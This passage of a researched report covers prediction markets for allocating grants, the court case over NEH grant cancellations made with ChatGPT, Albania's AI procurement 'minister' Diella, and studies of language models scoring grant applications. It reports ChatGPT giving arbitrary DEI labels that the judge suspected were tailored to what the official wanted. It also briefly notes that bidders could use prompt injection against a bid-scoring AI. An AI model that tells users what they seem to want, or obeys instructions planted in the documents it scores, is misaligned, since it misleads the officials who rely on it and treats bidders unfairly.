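In July 2025 the Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a successor to the Optimism trial with real money. Traders forecast TVL for each of four lending projects with and without a $100,000 grant, and the project with the largest difference won. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 in five days and chose Morpho. Its average TVL over the next 30 days was $207 million, 11.8% above the forecast. That error was much smaller than those in the Optimism trial, but Morpho's "not funded" market never settled, so nobody can check the difference that won it the grant. The markets were also expensive to set up. The Uniswap Foundation (2025) lists a commitment of $250,000 to Butter, the firm that ran both trials, though not for this grant alone.

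MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, uses markets to govern itself and the projects that raise money through it. The metric is the price of a project's own token. Traders buy and sell the token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and a proposal takes effect if the pass price exceeds the fail price by a set margin. Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, and the number of projects governed this way grew from two to eight.

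In October 2025 the market rejected a plan to sell $6 million of MetaDAO's tokens to two venture capital firms at a roughly 30% discount. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that trading on the plan totaled about $878,800 and that the token's price rose more than 16% when the plan failed. In June 2026 another market approved a buyout of token holders in the ZKFG project, with $647,450 traded, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take-private as ZKFG-008 passes*.

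Ranger Finance, a trading platform, is harder to judge. It raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026. Some token holders then accused the team of misrepresenting its business figures before the sale, and in March the market approved a liquidation that returned more than $5 million to holders. In May the company announced that it was closing without fully paying its staff and suppliers, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit*. A co-founder partly blamed the liquidation. Investors got back much of their money, which is what the mechanism is meant to do. But a token's price reflects what holders expect to gain, so unpaid wages lower it only if holders expect to bear the cost.

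Many of MetaDAO's decisions have also been fairly easy. Pine Analytics' *The Bull Case for $META*, written by an analyst who favours the token, finds that markets usually reject attempts to buy tokens below the current price and nearly always approve buybacks when a token trades below the value of the project's assets. Traders can work out both answers from the price, so these decisions are weaker evidence that a market can judge which of 22 young projects deserves a grant. Hanson has a stake in the outcome too. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* records that MetaDAO engaged him as an adviser for 0.1% of its token supply.

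### Thin trading, interested traders and gamed metrics

When a market has few active traders, each has a lot of power. One Optimism participant, who started with only 100 play tokens, hesitated to sell because his trade would have changed the top five. The fifth and sixth projects were only about $36,000 apart in forecast growth, but only the fifth won a market grant. Trading can also be uneven across markets. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes a trial alongside a Filecoin grant round in which traders were notably more active when predicting which projects would receive the most money than when predicting which would receive the least. Few traders may therefore try to expose weak applications, even if a fund hopes they will.

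People who would benefit from a grant can also trade in the market that decides it. Participants in the Optimism trial complained that project teams could easily coordinate to bid up their own forecasts, which was free because the trial used play money. Real money makes manipulation more expensive. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* describes a trader who spent $250,000 trying to push through a proposal to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price, and failed. This is encouraging, but the trader stood to gain little. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that someone who stands to receive a large payment can afford to hold the price up, while the loss is spread over many holders, each of whom has little reason to trade against the manipulator. Its remedies include reviewers who reject vague or abusive proposals before trading starts. Those reviewers could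 also block good proposals or let through their own, so the market would again depend on a committee.

A metric can mislead even if nobody manipulates the market price. TVL rises when a project pays people to deposit money, and it can fall again when the payments stop. Morpho spent its grant on a rewards campaign, and the market settled after 30 days. TVL in dollars also rises when the deposited currencies gain value. Before the trial, forum member joanbp warned in *Futarchy experiment* that forecasters would favour the projects most open to hype, because prizes depended on growth of any kind. The organisers agreed that they needed a metric that projects could chase without doing harm.

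Someone must also decide what value the metric reached. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, holders of a separate token vote on disputed results, and a small group of large holders often determines the answer, according to *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026).

### What AI traders change

AI traders could increase trading in thin markets. A person needs hours to read 22 applications and bet on each, for a prize that most forecasters will not win, while a language model can do it cheaply. AI traders would also help with random decisions, since a trader with almost no costs can still profit when only one bet in 20 settles.

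More accounts do not necessarily bring more information. Suspected bots made up about nine in ten of Optimism's sign-ups. When every account comes with free play tokens, automated sign-ups are a Sybil attack, in which one person gains influence by opening many accounts. Betting real money removes that advantage, because extra accounts bring no extra money.

Traders with real stakes can still make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that leading models share many forecasting errors, so averaging their forecasts removes little of the error. A market can do better than an average because a person who notices a shared mistake can bet against it, but she needs enough money to outweigh the models. Heavy trading among the models could also make a wrong price look well tested. Some designs use a human check instead of waiting for a real outcome. In Deep Funding, for example, AI models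 compete to match a jury.

Hanson expects decision markets to matter a great deal even if powerful AI arrives soon. Better forecasters would reduce errors like those in the Optimism trial, but they would not resolve the dispute over causation. In the example with 10 and 0, the traders knew how the board would decide and knew that funding had no effect, yet their prices showed a gain of 10.

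## AI in government spending: US humanities grants and Albanian procurement

In the spring of 2025, two US officials used a language model to help cancel grants under a criterion that nobody had defined, whereas traders in the Optimism trial knew which number they were forecasting. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, books, archives and museum exhibitions. Within three days the officials cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 7 May, the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that the officials had no authority to make them. Her opinion draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so it documents the model's part in the decision in close detail.

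### How a grant got onto the list

The National Endowment for the Humanities normally decides on grants slowly. Panels of experts read each application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens reviews it, and the chair makes the final decision. Chairs have followed the council more than 90% of the time. An official with about two decades at the agency could recall only a couple of cancelled awards, in cases where the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

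In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". The review at the NEH then took this course:

1. Staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated how strongly each promoted those themes: high, medium, low or not applicable (N/A).
2. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, and neither had any experience of government or grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".
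3. Fox took the grants that staff had rated N/A and gave ChatGPT the short description of each from the staff spreadsheet, with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters.
4. He merged the two sets of results. Every grant that staff had flagged counted as DEI, even if they had rated it low, and so did every grant with a yes from ChatGPT. He copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale".
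5. Fox and Cavanaugh presumed that the remaining grants were wasteful and kept only a few that suited the new administration, such as the papers of George Washington.

Fox did not define DEI in the prompt and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh opened any of the applications. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description, its size and whether any money was left.

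Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the merged list without learning that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons in it. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that cancelling a grant was not justified if the rationale revealed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox then sent the cancellation letters from an email account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, McDonald kept formal authority but lost real authority to Fox and Cavanaugh, rather than to the model.

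The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by the grantees' side, gives totals of 1,162 N/A grants and 1,057 grants that ended up marked as DEI. McMahon counts about 1,477 grants on the lists to cancel and about 40 spared. If these figures all cover the same pool of grants, subtraction gives a rough breakdown.

| Staff rating | ChatGPT's answer | Grants (approximate) | Outcome |
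|---|---|---|---|
| High, medium or low | Not needed | 350 | Cancelled |
| N/A | Yes | 700 | Cancelled |
| N/A | No | 420 | Cancelled as presumed waste |
| N/A | No | 40 | Kept |

By this count, ChatGPT's answers put slightly less than half of the cancelled grants on the list, and staff ratings put about a quarter there. The officials cancelled the rest without any DEI label.

ChatGPT also flagged about 60% of the grants that staff had cleared. This is not a fair comparison of the model with the staff, because staff judged whether a grant promoted DEI, while the prompt covered any grant related to DEI at all.

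### Dutch houses, plastics and veterans

Some of ChatGPT's answers are hard to defend under any definition of DEI. It classed the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, as DEI because the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. It did the same for a project to digitise old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, because sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also included a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities over their building codes, and its explanation only restated the topic.

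That last answer is about 180 characters long and opens with "This description", a phrase the full prompt forbade. Unless Fox varied the prompt, the model failed to follow instructions that a spreadsheet formula could have checked.

ChatGPT's other answers followed a pattern. One grant would have paid for discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT marked it as DEI because it recognised the contributions of Chinese Americans. Another would have paid for veterans and residents of West Texas to discuss literature about war. ChatGPT answered no to that one because the project "focuses on veterans".

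McMahon suspects that the model guessed from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is plausible, since language models tend to give users what they seem to want, but the model also answered no several hundred times. The wording of the prompt may explain the results just as well, because almost any humanities project relates in some way to culture, identity or access. The required format made things worse, because a model that must begin with yes or no answers before it writes any reasoning, and the explanation that follows tends to justify that answer.

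### What the court decided

McMahon found three separate violations, and any one of them would have sunk the cancellations.

The simplest point is that Congress gave DOGE no power over the grants. It gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, acting with the council's advice, and the law bases the consequences after an award on whether the recipient has met the award's purposes. The president's executive orders could not give DOGE that power, because such orders can direct how officials use their existing powers but cannot create new ones. The orders also described DOGE as an adviser, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that its role was purely advisory. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider", but the judge did not believe him, given his own email and his inability to explain why some grants had survived.

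The second violation was of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A government may choose its own message without funding everyone else's. The government's lawyers relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that kept abortion out of federally funded family-planning projects. McMahon found that case different for two reasons. First, Congress itself had written the limit in *Rust*, but it had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. Second, NEH grants pay for scholars' own speech, as the agency acknowledges in its standard disclaimer. She therefore held that cancelling grants because of the views they seemed to express was viewpoint discrimination. She also held that targeting grants because the Biden administration had awarded them violated the First Amendment, as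 discrimination based on political association.

The third holding rests on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Courts uphold racial classifications only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and the tests for religion and sex are also demanding. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases the only recorded rationale for a DEI label was that the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. One such project was a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. Asked why it counted as DEI, Fox testified that it was "focused on a singular race". The government said it was pursuing merit and cutting waste, but nobody had compared the merit of any two grants.

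The ruling allows a new administration to fund different subjects, within the law that created the agency. It also does not forbid using AI to review grants.

### Whose decision the model's answer was

The government also argued that if grants had been classified by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. McMahon rejected this argument because officials had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and pasted the answers into the list they used to decide which grants to end. She concluded that when a government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

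Fox had described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediary step. But the government could not identify any grant that he kept because he reviewed the model's rationale and disagreed with it. At his deposition he defended several of the answers. His agreement with them made the case easier, though the reasoning does not seem to depend on it. Officials who adopt the software's answer are responsible for the decision, whether they checked the answer carefully or never read it.

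In the NEH case, the user of an AI tool blamed the tool for its output. In the SCHUFA case, before the EU's Court of Justice, the maker of a score instead blamed the lenders who used it. The two rulings apply different law, but together they leave little room for makers and users to blame each other. Neither settles what the maker of a general-purpose model might owe, and the NEH grantees did not sue OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

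Using the model left unusually good evidence. Fox's spreadsheet held the prompt, the answers and a stated reason for each yes, and Judge McMahon quoted dozens of those reasons. A person who skims 1,162 descriptions and crosses out most of them may leave no record of why. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had automatically deleted the officials' messages. McMahon declined to impose sanctions for the loss, partly because the surviving record was already damning enough.

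That evidence came out only because people sued. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. It handed over about 3,700 more after the court ordered a fuller search. A grantee who received the standard letter in April 2025 could not have known that a model had been involved or what it had been asked.

### A remedy without payment

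McMahon declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify every recipient, and permanently barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an interim order in 2025 had already kept the agency from giving the money to others.

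The judge did not order the government to pay. Claims for money owed under a federal contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, so a grantee who wins may still have to sue again there. The lost time is harder to restore. Getting the cancellation letters withdrawn took 13 months, compared with three days to send them. One plaintiff, the writer Elizabeth Kadetsky, had to take a year's leave from her university as a condition of her $60,000 grant. DOGE cancelled the grant weeks before the leave was due to begin, and the year was over by the time of the ruling.

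It was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). In August 2025, the scholarly societies had appealed the part of the interim ruling that dismissed some of their claims. The appeals court refused that September to speed up their appeal.

### What a better model would have fixed

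Four things went wrong at the NEH, and a better model would affect each differently. A weak chatbot is therefore at most a partial explanation for the Albany house and Boston Pops cases.

Model error is the only one of these problems that a stronger model would plainly reduce. It would probably not link Dutch colonial architecture to DEI, and it would keep to a character limit. But a no from ChatGPT rarely saved a grant. Of the roughly 460 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, about 40 survived, or one in eleven. Suppose half of ChatGPT's 700 yes answers were wrong and a perfect model had corrected all 350. At the same survival rate, about 30 more grants would have been saved out of nearly 1,500. Even that estimate may be too high, because McDonald could propose exceptions only for grants about the American Revolution or for cancellations that would look bad.

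The vague criterion is mostly a human failure. If the prompt had left room for it, a better model might have asked what Fox meant by DEI or pointed out that "at all" would cover nearly everything, but it could not have known his answer. Fox testified that he considered any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion to be DEI. If he had written that into the prompt, the answers would have been more consistent, and the discrimination would have been obvious to anyone who read the instructions.

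A few sentences about a research project don't show a person or a more capable model how it will be carried out. A more capable model could at least respond that the information is insufficient, but Fox's prompt allowed only yes or no. Giving the model the full applications would have helped, and trials in which models score complete applications suggest how much. DOGE also had access to the agency's many staff who had read the full applications.

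DOGE lacked the authority to cancel grants, whether it used an AI model or a panel of experts to select them. A more accurate model would not have prevented the constitutional violations either. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether the DEI label was correct, because the officials had cancelled grants for carrying it. A perfectly accurate model would arguably have been worse, because it would have identified disfavoured viewpoints more reliably.

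The staff ratings support this. Experienced NEH staff, working without a chatbot, rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of land, and they rated Nicole Jenkins's study of Black women's experiences "medium". Both grants ended up on the list, and the court's ruling covers them as well as the grants that ChatGPT flagged. The staff had been told to find such grants and apparently did so with some care. They also left 1,162 grants alone, which suggests that human reviewers with a narrower question would have done less damage, although most of those grants were cancelled anyway.

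A quick spot check would have caught the model's errors. At his deposition, McDonald looked at a handful of the rationales and found that several made no sense. He could have done the same in March 2025 if anyone had told him where they came from. Fox might not have listened, though, since he overruled the objections that McDonald did make.

### Diella, a minister without a ministry

Unlike the NEH officials, who kept quiet about their model, Albania's government publicized its own. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as a minister for public procurement, which covers everything the state buys from private firms. He promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. Albania has a long history of procurement scandals and hopes to join the European Union, so the promise mattered abroad as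 well.

Diella does not have the same legal status as a human minister. Albania's constitution reserves the post for people who could sit in parliament, meaning adult citizens, and opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he is accountable for any power it exercises. McMahon similarly held that officials answer for the tools they choose, although her ruling has no force in Albania.

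Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents. AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, developed it with Microsoft. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step, but at the launch the government did not explain how the system would score a bid or who could overrule it. A good record of helping people obtain documents is little evidence that a system can judge competing bids to build a hospital.

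Later that autumn Rama announced 83 more assistants, one for each member of parliament from his party, to follow debates and advise them. These assistants would not award contracts. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. AKSHI built and runs Diella, but the accusation is unproven and does not concern any of Diella's decisions.

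### Bribery and the people around the machine

Rama's argument has some merit. Software can't gain from a bribe, has no relatives to favour and has no job to lose. If it scores the bids instead of an official, bidders can no longer bribe that official to raise their scores. A system that applies the same instructions to every bid also makes favouritism easier to find, since an auditor can rerun the same bids and compare the results.

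But scoring bids is only one step, and people control the others. Suppose a town wants to hire a firm to maintain its roads. Someone decides that the work is needed, writes the specification, sets the conditions for bidders and later approves changes to the price. If a bribed official requires five years' experience with a machine that only one local firm owns, three cheaper bidders fail the condition. Diella could apply the rule correctly and still give the contract to the firm that paid the bribe. Bidders can also rig the result by agreeing in advance who will submit the lowest price.

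The people who run the system write the prompt, set the weight of price against quality, choose the model and decide which documents it sees. If 50 officials each score an equal share of tenders, a firm that bribes one of them gains influence over a fiftieth of the contracts, but if one system scores every tender, bribing the person who can edit its instructions could influence them all. A small change, such as extra weight for "local experience", might favour the same firm for years and look like ordinary policy. Bidders could also try prompt injection, which doesn't require a corrupt official.

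A machine cannot be bribed, but its operator can, so using one to score tenders is a fairly weak protection against corruption in procurement. Bribing the operator is riskier than bribing a human evaluator if the government publishes the criteria before bidding opens, an outside body logs every change to the prompt, and auditors rescore a random sample of tenders by hand. Without these safeguards, using a machine may only make the bribe harder to see. None of them would deal with a rigged specification, which needs a person who knows enough about road machinery to ask why the condition is there.

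The NEH case illustrates the same point without any bribery. ChatGPT had no stake in cancelling a grant, but this didn't protect anyone, because the people who wrote the prompt had their own purpose.

### Flagging grants and deciding on them

In 2026 the White House budget office took an interest in a tool to flag grants, with the assurance that officials would make the decisions. Officials also made the decisions at the NEH, but they had agreed in advance not to keep any grant with a DEI label. Whenever ChatGPT labeled a grant as DEI, the grant would therefore be cut unless someone broke that rule.

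An assurance of this kind means more if officials have time to read the applications. ChatGPT flagged about 700 grants that staff had cleared. An official who spent one hour on each application would need more than four months of full-time work, but Fox and Cavanaugh finished the whole review in three weeks. The budget office could let others check its assurance by publishing how many flags officials dismiss and whether they had the full application when they decided.

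## Language models as grant reviewers

Two experts who read the same grant application often score it very differently. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores for 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, one for social science and one for engineering and physical science. Two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Members of the final selection panels agreed more closely, at 0.38, but they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so they weren't judging independently.

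### How much experts agree

The reliability of grant scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.50 on a similar scale in seven earlier studies, according to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three, who assessed each proposal for a large EU research scheme.

Some disagreement between reviewers comes from confusion about what the scores mean. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 75 public health professors in which a short training video made scores more accurate and more consistent, even among experienced reviewers. Choosing reviewers differently may help less. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that possible explanations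 for disagreement, such as the reviewers' experience and expertise, mostly had small effects.

Expert juries have other weaknesses. Thelwall and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers are harsher on applications close to their own expertise, which gives an advantage to any application that no specialist reads. In a field with rival schools of thought, the score may depend on the reviewer's school. Reviewers are also hard to recruit, and they refuse nine in ten requests to review for UK Research and Innovation, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026).

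Some disagreement among reviewers is reasonable, since a statistician and a doctor ought to notice different things in a proposal for a drug trial. *Registered report protocol* acknowledges this, but it also quotes a literature review that found that peer review predicts later research performance weakly at best.

The most direct test of a jury is to have a second jury judge the same cases. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, did this with a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 two separate committees reviewed 882 papers and disagreed about accepting 203 of them, or 23%. Committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. *Inconsistency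 in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the 2014 committees also agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite unanimous verdicts on 24 papers, so a unanimous decision does not guarantee that another panel would agree.

### What a model's agreement score means

The best model that Thelwall and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.19 with individual reviewers. On its own that looks like a failure, but the reviewers managed only 0.24 with one another. Suppose each reviewer's score consists of a quality that all reviewers recognise plus independent noise. If two reviewers correlate at *r*, even a flawless judge of that shared quality would correlate with one reviewer at only

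√*r* = √0.24 ≈ 0.49

If the model's errors are also independent of the reviewers' errors, its correlation with the shared quality is about 0.19/0.49 = 0.39, compared with 0.49 for a single reviewer. The model is worse than a reviewer, though not hopelessly so. (The "shared quality" may include shared prejudices, such as a fondness for fashionable methods, and the arithmetic can't separate the two.)

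High agreement can also mislead. A model that rejected every application would agree 90% of the time with a panel that funds one in ten.

These results probably understate what AI can do. The research councils allowed only models that could run on a secure computer cut off from the internet, so the researchers used small ones. The models also received only two sections of each application, while the reviewers judged all six. The models' scores were too high and too bunched together to use with a fixed pass mark. In one funding round, the reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.82 on a six-point scale, and Gemma's had a standard deviation of 0.29. Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared rankings, after averaging ten scores from differently worded prompts.

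At the National Endowment for the Humanities, ChatGPT had seen only a short description of each grant. The evidence that full applications would help is weaker than one might expect. Thelwall and colleagues describe an earlier test on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994, in which Gemma's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries and at 0.24 when it read the full text. With such a small sample, the difference may be due to chance.

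### A tournament at Stanford

Stanford Impact Labs, a university fund for research on social problems, receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Generalist reviewers cut them to about 15, which specialists then study. The fund's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial of AI for the first cut.

Several AI agents wrote background reports on each letter, including a review of the relevant research. Another agent then compared the letters in pairs, choosing the stronger one in each of more than a thousand matches. The lab used the results to rank the letters with the Elo system from chess, in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.

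The lab treated its own funding decisions on more than 200 applications over four years as the correct answers. The AI system was as good as the generalists at identifying the proposals that the lab eventually funded. It ranked a year's letters in two days for about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual process. The lab calls this a tenfold saving, though its figures come to fifteenfold. The lab also intends to keep having people review every proposal, so for now the $200 is an extra cost.

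Nobody checked whether the funded projects did any good, or whether the rejected ones would have done better. The benchmark also favoured the generalists, because a letter they cut could never be funded, and this makes the AI system's parity more impressive. But the background reports may have revealed some answers, because an agent searching for research on a topic could find work that an old grant had paid for.

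The AI system's shortlists differed somewhat from the reviewers', perhaps in ways that affect some fields or methods more than others. The lab says no objective benchmark exists, and it could not tell whether the differences reflected bias or better judgement. In its 2025–26 round, the lab showed the AI reports to decision-makers just before they settled the shortlist. The reports included points about borderline proposals that the reviewers had missed, and the lab later used them to help choose specialists and prepare interview questions.

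### Pass, fail and "to review" at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, lets a model decide the clear cases in its first screening. The tool estimates each entry's probability of passing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide only the entries marked "To Review". MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff rejected most of these, from 59% in the economic category to 73% in health.

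Staff also checked 80 of the tool's pass-or-fail decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an entry that staff would have failed, which only adds some reading time at the next stage. In the other two, the tool had failed an entry that staff passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one and that the other would not have reached the semi-finals anyway.

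MIT Solve treated its staff's judgement as the correct answer and checked only 80 entries. If half of those were fails, one wrong fail in 40 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. MIT Solve also did not measure how often two staff members agreed on the same entries, so a second person could have done better or worse than 70 out of 80.

The tool's reasons were less reliable than its verdicts. When staff and the tool both failed an entry, staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong in 53% of cases. They considered 63% of its longer written explanations good enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve has decided not to send them yet. A wrong reason is a problem even when the verdict is right, because an applicant who appeals has to argue against the stated reason. *SAGE* (2026) presents a system designed to address this by dividing a grant review into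 228 small judgements, each tied to evidence in the application, so that a reviewer can find and correct mistaken ones.

### How a recommendation changes the screener

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which a model only advised human screeners. The researchers recruited 72 people connected with MIT Solve and 156 students to screen 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 health competition. In one condition, screeners worked alone. In another, they saw a pass or fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 on each of five criteria. In the third, they also saw the model's written reasons. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, with a timer set to two and a half minutes per entry.

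Three of the criteria were fairly factual, such as whether the entrant had a working prototype. Two were matters of opinion, such as whether an entry deserved an outside reviewer's time.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed by people alone | Passed with a bare recommendation | Passed with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
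| Fail on a matter of opinion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

GPT-4's written reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria. On matters of opinion they swayed people much more, even though screeners working alone had disagreed with GPT-4 on three-quarters of these entries. Experts were swayed about as much as students. GPT-4 produces both its verdict and its reasons by predicting likely text, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that the verdict is sound.

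The main results measure how far screeners' decisions shifted, not whether they improved. A supplementary comparison used ratings from outside judges. By those ratings, screeners who saw only the AI system's recommendations chose better entries than screeners who worked alone or who also saw the system's reasons. This finding is tentative because there were only 48 entries, but it counts against the common assumption that an AI system's explanations help people catch its mistakes.

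The experiment also shows how an agreement rate can make a model look better than it is. People working alone agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of decisions. They passed 68% of entries and GPT-4 passed 42%, so independent random decisions at those rates would have agreed about 47% of the time (0.68 × 0.42 + 0.32 × 0.58). GPT-4's pass rate was low because Lane and colleagues had set its threshold to meet MIT Solve's aim of rejecting more than half of all entries.

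### TASTE: choosing between two proposals

In a more demanding test, most models did no better than guessing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote all the proposals.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers comparing proposals on the same question preferred the same one only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal in 77% of them.

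The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the label 60% of the time. With a margin of error of about ten points either way, that is only narrowly better than chance, and no other model clearly did better than chance.

Part of the trouble was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, mostly preferring the proposal that the researcher liked less. Swapping the order of the two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which suggests that a tournament like Stanford's should run every match in both orders.

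The human figure of 77% applies to pairs chosen because someone had a clear preference, so it may not hold for an ordinary jury, which has to decide the unclear ones too. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal and 23% because the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and a jury can have the same problems. Both the researchers and the models may have been capable of better judgement. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had no web search and did little reasoning.

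Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol both scored near chance on this test, although Baig and colleagues count them among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Models can still do well at other kinds of research work. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts worked on eight AI research problems, where they could design an experiment, see the result and design the next one. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best experts to reach the same score. A grant reviewer has to decide before seeing any results. That may explain much of the difference between the two tests, though they also used different tasks and models.

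### Why weak entries are easier to spot

Screening out weak applications is probably easier than ranking good ones, for a statistical reason. Reviewers' noise stays about the same whatever they read, but good applications differ less from one another than a whole pool does. Suppose that differences in quality account for 60% of the variation in scores across the whole pool and noise for the other 40%, so that reliability is 0.6. If a fund looks only at the best 18% of applications, and quality follows a bell curve, about 21% of the variation in quality remains. Reliability then falls to

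(0.21 × 0.6) / (0.21 × 0.6 + 0.4) ≈ 0.24

Actual reviews show a similar pattern. Several of the seven studies that found low reliability had covered only the better applications, in one case the top 18%, and an analysis of full pools found reliability of about 0.6. At NeurIPS in 2021, agreement between two committees was 35% better than chance at the actual acceptance rate. If the conference had accepted only the papers they chose for special presentation, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common, which is 8% better than chance.

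At NeurIPS, a second review would have accepted only 14.9% of rejected papers and turned down 50.6% of accepted ones. The first figure is weaker evidence of consistent reviewing than it looks, because when a conference rejects most papers, even committees choosing at random agree on most rejections. Random committees would have accepted 22.7% of each other's rejected papers and turned down 77.3% of each other's accepted ones, so both actual rates are about a third lower than chance would produce. The low reversal rate among rejections is still useful to a fund, whatever its cause.

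Wrongly rejecting an application is harder to correct than wrongly advancing one, because nobody reads a rejected application again. The Spanish foundation La Caixa therefore uses a model only to select applications for a short human review. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, two experts review the applications with the lowest AI scores, and the foundation rejects an application at this stage only if both experts also consider it weak. All other applications go on to three detailed reviews.

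If the model and each of the two experts would wrongly reject one good application in five, and their mistakes were independent, the procedure would lose 0.2³ = 0.8% of good applications. The true loss is probably higher, because experts who know that only low-scoring applications reach them this way can infer the model's recommendation. Lane and colleagues found that a bare recommendation to fail shifted people's decisions by about 20 percentage points.

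### How applicants respond

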